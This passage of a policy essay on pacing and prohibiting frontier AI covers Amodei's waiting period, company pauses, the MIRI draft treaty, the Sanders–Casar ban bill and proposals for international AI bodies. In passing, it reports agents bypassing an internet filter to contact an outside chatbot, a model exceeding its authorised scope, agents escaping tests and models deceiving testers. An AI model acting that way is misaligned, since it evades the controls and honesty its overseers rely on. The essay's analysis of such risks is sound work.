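He doesn't want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Other supporters of preparation are less sure that a slowdown is worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the employees' letter for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found good evidence that AI research is heading towards automation, but thought it less clear that this would speed up capabilities much or create severe risks. They would set thresholds now and act only if AI research crosses them. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research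 to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. Three are mandatory risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Another is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

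A simplified example shows why. Suppose each model takes 90 days to help produce its successor, and nobody makes progress during the waiting period. A company would produce about four generations a year without a wait and about two with a 75-day wait. If automation cut the work to 30 days, the company would produce about twelve generations a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. The rule therefore slows development by a larger factor as AI research gets faster, which is when people most need time to study each model. In practice the effect would be smaller, since human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

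The remaining principle comes close to a capability limit. If a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could block its training or deployment. But a developer that met the standards could go ahead, however capable its model was. How far this differs from a ban depends on whether anyone can meet the standards for superintelligence. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, while many who want a ban think nobody yet knows how.

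### Does restraint survive competition?

A company that slows down voluntarily can lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Sceptics therefore expect companies to drop their promises as soon as keeping them hurts their business, and Anthropic is a good example. Its safety policy used to include a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The argument is reasonable, but any company competing to develop AI could use it to justify not pausing.

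The companies did pause some work later in the year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August while it strengthened its controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused more training after an agent got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

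These pauses followed incidents or bad test results. Anthropic's delay in November is more interesting because the company said no incident triggered it. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its behaviour. It will wait longer if the work isn't ready. It is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

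Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. So restraint was still possible despite competition, and Bengio has a point when he says that companies choose to race.

Events that month also support the sceptics. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from Bulgaria, points out that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, before it announced the delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. With commitments that large,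 Anthropic can afford a six-week delay, but a year-long one would be much harder to sustain.

Judging by the record, companies will pause for weeks, at times they choose, mostly after something has gone wrong. No leading company has yet paused for long while its rivals moved ahead, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on pledges. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly when Amodei's own company is in the lead.

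Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, so he wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. A law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting inside the United States, because Google and OpenAI would have to wait too. His chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

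## The case for prohibiting superintelligence by treaty

Supporters of a ban go further than Amodei. They want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely.

The best-known text from supporters of a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that it calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023.

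More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the statement within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the supporters. A comment under a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The breadth of support is impressive, but a one-sentence statement can attract so many people partly because it leaves out who would enforce the ban and what it would cost.

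### The argument in five premises

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. His case, which other supporters of a ban largely share, comes down to this:

1. Someone may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can show that it would stay under human control.
3. If people lost control, they might never regain it.
4. A builder anywhere would endanger people everywhere.
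5. A ban therefore has to be international.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the median expert doesn't expect even AGI until around 2050. Miotti argues that a ban gets harder to enforce every year, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor. The fullest draft treaty comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. These are good reasons to start tracking chips and negotiating now, but weaker reasons for an immediate ban. If superintelligence were not coming until 2060, banning it in 2027 would give up decades of progress for very little.

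On control, Miotti points out that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and that Amodei himself has said people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside one. Optimists answer that AI could do the missing safety research. Scher and colleagues think this plan faces a dilemma. An early AGI may be too weak to solve the control problem. A stronger one might solve it, but people would have to build it before they knew how to control it. They argue that nobody should be confident in the plan, though they don't claim it must fail.

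Nobody can currently show that superintelligence would be controllable. Developers failed to contain even the far weaker agents that escaped from tests in 2026. But a lack of proof that superintelligence is safe does not prove that it is dangerous, so the argument needs the third premise to explain why the builders should carry the burden of proof.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that societies recover from disasters and can strengthen their defences in advance. Scher and colleagues reply that for some technologies, such as biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defence, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get the new tools first. They also say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that nuclear regulators guard against risks hundreds of times less likely.

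The evidence for the 10% figure is weaker than it seems. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing. But the premise would matter even at 1%, because a 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths.

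On the fourth premise, supporters of a ban disagree with Trump, who assumes that the first country to build superintelligence wins. Miotti argues that superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, not a weapon that anyone controls, so no country has an interest in building it, even at home. This follows only if superintelligence is uncontrollable. If its builders did keep control, the danger to everyone else would be concentrated power. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world.

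On this argument, the ban must be international. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The usual objection is that some country will cheat or refuse to join. Miotti replies that Nvidia designs most of the best chips, one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines they require. Large data centres are also visible from space. Treaty members could respond to countries that refused to join with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

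Miotti adds that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was impossible, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived this so far, but on Miotti's own premises, a single failure of a ban on superintelligence could be fatal.

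Some supporters would begin with national laws. On 24 September 2026, the president of the Future of Life Institute asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable and executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement and other very dangerous capabilities, and shut non-compliant companies out of its market (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). His statement does not mention a treaty. The threat of exclusion from a large market could put real pressure on foreign developers, but it would have little effect on a company that kept its best model for internal use.

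### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Campaigners have drafted treaties before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft makes a similar proposal in much more detail and describes all of its numbers as best guesses.

Article I commits each country not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so, and to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it. The last commitment matters because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

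Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft requires members to assume, without proof of intent, that any developer who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. They must agree on every new policy, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that handles day-to-day operations. The head of that body can tighten a threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Limiting the council to these two members reflects who builds frontier AI and keeps decisions fast. However, more than 190 other countries would be asked to accept limits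 set by a council on which they have no vote, which India or France might be reluctant to do.

Article IV contains the limits on training:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
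| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the computation that triggers extra duties in Europe and a hundredth of the Californian threshold. The hypothetical model from earlier, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would escape the heavier rules in both places but be illegal under this draft. Training a new copy of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also be illegal. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, since many are freely available and nobody could recall them.

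Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they proposed limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Chips and research

Article V would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them under monitoring. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

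The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rules in theory, but only very slowly.

Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and sets a presumption against selling AI chips to anyone outside the treaty, which gives countries a reason to join. Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and power readings would help distinguish running an old model from training a new one. If the technical body could not tell the difference, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

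These controls would fail within a few years if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and the sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in roughly four weeks. A single breakthrough could have the same effect with much less warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have saved about two years of ordinary progress.

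The draft therefore also restricts research, starting with Article VIII, if it makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### Enforcement and exit

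The draft provides a process for settling disputes, followed by what it calls protective actions. Members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage or a military strike. A country's chips would also be easier to disable because they would be in monitored facilities. These measures are much stronger than the usual treaty remedy, which lets compliant parties stop complying too, but they could also start a war if members misread what a data centre was doing.

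The halt would last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They also plan for the possibility that a country withdraws from the treaty early. The council could cap the world's yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, and both of its members would have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment after considering whether the buyer might withdraw.

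A country that left the treaty would still have its data centres. If members destroyed their chips and factories instead, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others much more time to react. Scher and colleagues let members keep their chips because they wanted people to go on benefiting from existing models, and they admit they may have struck the wrong balance.

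The draft may also be going out of date. In November 2025, it described itself as technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once. It warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to restrict running models as well as training them. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research. If he is right, a treaty signed now might already need the more intrusive limits on running models.

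### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed hard legal caps on the computation used to train an AI system and the computation it uses while running, a few months before the MIRI draft. The training cap is meant to stop a system from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap is meant to stop it from working too fast, since he thinks superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. Security features like those in modern phones would be built into AI chips to help enforce both caps.

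Aguirre also draws the line in a different place. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with one or two of these can be very useful and still manageable. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in its field but can't do anything else, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. He calls such systems Tool AI and wants companies to build more of them.

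Much of his plan would push companies in that direction without a ban. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would be shielded from strict liability. Scherer's 2016 certification plan relied on a similar incentive. His own plan would also require safety guarantees before the most dangerous systems could be developed.

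The two proposals also differ in timing. Aguirre would start with national oversight and liability and build towards international agreements, while the MIRI team designed its treaty first and then worked out the stages leading up to it. Aguirre's operating cap fills a gap in the MIRI draft, but it would affect ordinary customers much more, because running models is what they pay for. Regulators would also need a rule for whether agents that exchange messages and work together, as 1,200 of OpenAI's did in July, count as one system or many.

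### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put a ban into American law before any treaty exists. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cited both the summer's escapes and the promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

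The definition changed during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, first covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some chatbots already on sale would arguably have qualified. By 23 September the ban applied to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

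Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests, so the bill could make today's products illegal if the regulator interpreted the ban on deception strictly.

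The regulator would be a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific advisers. All development of advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI. After the pause, companies would submit their plans before developing a model and would need approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

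People who broke or evaded the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that companies would face a "corporate death penalty", under which a court could force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This would be a far greater threat to a large AI company than California's $1 million fines.

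The department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and the United States would use tools such as export controls to prevent others from building it. Congress can require this by law, but it cannot make other countries agree or a reluctant president negotiate energetically.

A weakness of the plan is that the American pause would come before an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without one. New federal rules commonly take a year or more to write, and this department would first have to be created. If the MIRI team's estimate of a six-month lead is about right, the pause could outlast the lead. Sanders answers that the two countries will have to cooperate anyway. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated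 a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### Support in Congress and outside

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But some groups that share the worry did not back it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

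The politics don't follow party lines neatly. Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that Sanders and Bannon are on the same side over data centres. But the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The November elections somewhat improved the prospects of Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, they had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, which the party will control from January 2027. However, bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and it will then compete with milder ideas, including Amodei's. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so in practice the sponsors will need some Republican support. Trump could also veto the bill, and he told the United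 Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

A ban before Trump leaves office in January 2029 therefore looks very unlikely. The new majority could hold hearings and might pass a narrower measure, such as compulsory testing. It can also raise the idea of a ban with the 2028 candidates, which may be the most the sponsors can expect for now.

### Restrictions on research and speech

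Most of the objections so far would apply to any strict treaty, but a ban raises a few others. Its limits on research are probably the hardest to accept. They would restrict which ideas a mathematician may work on and perhaps which ones she may publish, whereas a training cap restricts how a company uses large numbers of chips. In the United States, a research ban would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds.

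Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", and say they would accept them only because the treaty would fail otherwise. They note that the American government already restricts the publication of some nuclear research. Those restrictions can be hard to enforce. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A training method that fits into a few pages would be just as hard to suppress, and would spread faster now.

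Tracking researchers and their chips would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this, but reply that a race to superintelligence threatens to give far more power to far fewer people. Their reply is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant, people would live under surveillance for decades before anyone was about to build it.

### What a long ban would cost

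Supporters of a ban say they want medical and scientific AI to continue. The MIRI draft includes exceptions, Aguirre favours Tool AI, and Casar has spoken of "medical breakthroughs". If specialised programs can deliver most of these breakthroughs, a ban would prevent few of them. But if curing the diseases of old age takes a system that can reason across all of biology and run its own experiments, the ban would block that system.

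The earlier estimate of the harm from delay can be extended to a 20-year ban. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of the world's 60 million annual deaths, the ban would lead to 60 million extra deaths. To save as many expected lives as it lost, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million deaths ÷ 8.2 billion people). Anyone who puts the risk near 10% should readily favor the ban on those terms.

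If advanced AI would prevent every death from the first year, 1.2 billion people would die during the ban whom AI could have saved, and the ban would have to lower the risk by nearly 15 percentage points. Even a ban that eliminated a 10% risk would then fail the test. But the assumption that AI would end all death within a year is absurdly generous, and the calculation again leaves out future generations. The length of the ban also matters a lot. A five-year halt is much easier to defend than an open-ended one, although Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough.

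### When would the ban end?

The texts all differ on when, if ever, the ban could be lifted. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus and public support, but doesn't specify who would measure either, or how many dissenting scientists would break the consensus. Sanders and Casar would make their ban permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a field of safety research with a record of success over many years, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open.

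Researchers may find it hard to build a record of success during a halt, since they could not train the more capable systems they would need to test their methods on. They could still learn a great deal from existing models, which people barely understand, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. But someone would eventually have to build a more powerful system to find out whether the methods worked.

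The ban could also outlast the danger for political reasons. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits could be permanently relaxed, so a country that was behind in AI could refuse in order to hold back its rival. As a possible way out, Scher and colleagues suggest a single, globally monitored project that would develop more advanced AI cautiously.

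## The case for a joint international institution

The jointly monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest as a way out of a ban would need an organisation to run it. Many people want such an organisation much sooner, with or without a ban. A treaty needs a permanent body to send out inspectors and to lower its thresholds when researchers find more efficient ways to train a model.

The AI summits have no permanent staff. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield notes that each summit's host government supplies the secretariat, and he suggests a permanent one that could check whether companies have kept their promises (Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons, are encouraged that governments have managed global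 dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argue that they must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*).

### Five jobs

People who call for "a global AI body" often have quite different bodies in mind. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible organisations. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. Most of what they found comes down to five jobs:

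| Job | A body that does it in another field | What it would mean for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Reports on what AI can do and how dangerous it is | Little research on future systems; political pressure |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Common safety rules for countries to adopt | AI changes faster than the rules |
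| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency | Checks on data centres and training runs | Governments and companies want to protect secrets |
| Share benefits | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Access to advanced AI for poorer countries | Dangerous technology may spread too |
| Build | CERN, for physics experiments | Joint development of advanced models | Theft, and disputes over control |

The UN already has a panel to assess the science of AI, partly because a body that only assesses the science cannot restrict what anyone does. The World AI Cooperation Organization aims to help with access and standards. No international body yet inspects frontier developers or builds frontier models.

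Sharing benefits can give countries a reason to accept inspection. Maas and Villalobos describe what Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard effect", in which a country with no chance of catching up may agree to stop trying in return for access to the leader's technology. The leader stays ahead and no longer has to worry about a rival. This could work well for most of the world, but probably not for China, which is only a few months behind and could still catch up.

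Sharing can also undermine the purpose of the restrictions. A model that can help engineers find security flaws in a power grid can also help an attacker find them. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that a body sharing advanced AI may have to exclude countries likely to use it for non-peaceful ends.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, develops nuclear safeguards, checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology for power and medicine. Its statute directs it to increase atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" while making sure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. It does not own the world's reactors. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, but the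 agency has no army and cannot impose general sanctions.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks. The certification scheme of Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues would examine a country's regulator. Belfield's agency could also monitor individual companies and data centres. National AI safety institutes would begin by testing models and comparing methods. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards at the AI summits, and the agency would later check compliance, remotely at first and eventually by visiting data centres. To encourage countries to join, a separate agreement would allow only countries that met the standards to import the most advanced chips.

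Belfield's paper is dated September 2024, when this route looked more feasible. Since then, the summits have changed direction and the United States has rejected global regulation.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Belfield answers that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes a lot of expensive equipment. By his count, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This is a good answer for training, but it doesn't help much once someone has copied a finished model. Belfield also accepts that his plans would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites,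 removed the need for giant data centres.

### Two versions of a "CERN for AI"

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its members pool money for machines that most of them could not afford alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. It has no authority over other laboratories, and any country may build its own collider.

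A "CERN for AI" can therefore be a shared laboratory without any ban. The version Ho and colleagues describe would bring leading researchers together to do safety research, give them computing power, and negotiate access to companies' models. The companies might resist, because an outside researcher could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues reply that researchers can do some testing without seeing a model's parameters, and can study the inner workings of older, less sensitive models. They also worry that the laboratory could draw safety experts away from the companies building the most powerful systems, and suggest that people could work for both.

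In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually means something more commercial. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a plan for a European institution to develop trustworthy AI. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel, two researchers at the think tank, put the cost at €30–35 billion and called the plan Europe's best chance of having a say. The European Commission has announced a smaller scheme, RAISE, which the centre hopes could become the research part of its plan. A critic argues in Science Business that the Commission's efforts fall far short of what is needed (*The European Commission is playing with words*).

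This may be good industrial policy, but it would add another competitor to the race, and a fairly small one. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed more than ten times as much to computing over the coming decade.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium with a shared laboratory. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would prohibit everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper's suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the later MIRI draft. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about twenty times as much. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

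Governments would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing power their customers use. Governments would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or that broke the rules.

The laboratory's researchers would start at roughly the level of GPT-4 and try to build an equally capable system that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more powerful, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Their first products would probably be scientific, such as new medicines, and all members would share them.

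*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the consortium, presents the global limit on computation as the thing that would free its researchers from a race. An invented example shows how. Two countries are equally close to AGI. Getting it alone is worth 100 points, sharing it is worth 50, and losing the race or causing a disaster is worth nothing. A careful project has a 5% chance of disaster and a rushed one has a 30% chance. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. The first country's expected points are:

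| | The other country is careful | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 47.5 | 0 |
| It rushes | 70 | 35 |

Each of the two countries expects more points if it rushes, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and expect 35 points each, although each could expect 47.5 if both were careful. In a joint laboratory, they share the result no matter whose researchers make the breakthrough. A careful project is then worth 47.5 points to each country and a rushed one 35, so neither has a reason to rush.

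The ban is needed because a member could still run a secret project. If that project was sure to finish first, it would be worth 70 points to a cheat who escaped detection. Cheating would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, and losing everything, rose above about 32%. For a country that thought rushing was no more dangerous than being careful, the threshold would be 50%. The consortium therefore depends heavily on detection and on whether governments believe warnings about the danger of rushing.

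Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to show that the plan was politically feasible. They imagined the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and then writing a treaty. Miotti has since focused on the ban itself, which he would start with bilateral agreements (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology once before. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and the new United Nations had set up a commission to decide how to control atomic energy. In March an American group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was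 among the group's advisers. Under the proposal, countries could still do safer work, such as medical research.

The group chose ownership because it did not trust inspection alone. If countries kept their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for, whereas any national plant would be a violation in itself if only the authority could run them. The consortium's ban follows the same logic, because a large training run outside the laboratory would be illegal whatever the developer meant to do with the model.

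President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

Baruch spoke on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks. He also refused to give up the veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go further without Soviet agreement. The talks stalled in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

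The order of the steps was a major reason the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to outsiders and abandon their bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. American leaders would not disarm on a promise alone. Soviet leaders also expected to be outvoted in an authority full of American allies. Baruch's attack on the veto made it easier for them to refuse, but Stalin was already racing to build a bomb and might have rejected any version.

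A joint AI laboratory would face the same problem of who gives up what first. The American lead is much shorter now than in 1946, so the United States has less to surrender, but China also has less reason to settle for a share. Ownership is also more complicated, because today's best models belong to companies whose shareholders would expect compensation, whereas in 1946 one government owned all the bombs.

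Rivals can sometimes manage smaller joint projects. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). But helping a rival measure its explosions is a much smaller commitment than sharing a bomb factory with it.

### Who would be in charge?

Who would be in control is an even greater worry with the consortium than with a global regulator, because the consortium would also own the technology. Maas and Villalobos cite Howard's warning that centralised control would favour companies that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal their models.

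In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill started from this danger in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he described as work in progress. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. A small group of democracies would own the project, with votes in proportion to their stakes, and the United States would hold 52%.

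With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote, which might make the plan acceptable in Washington. Protection against dictatorship would depend on the few decisions that needed other countries' consent, and on whether those countries held the model and some of the chips themselves. China would not be a founder, so under this version the most important race, between the United States and China, could continue.

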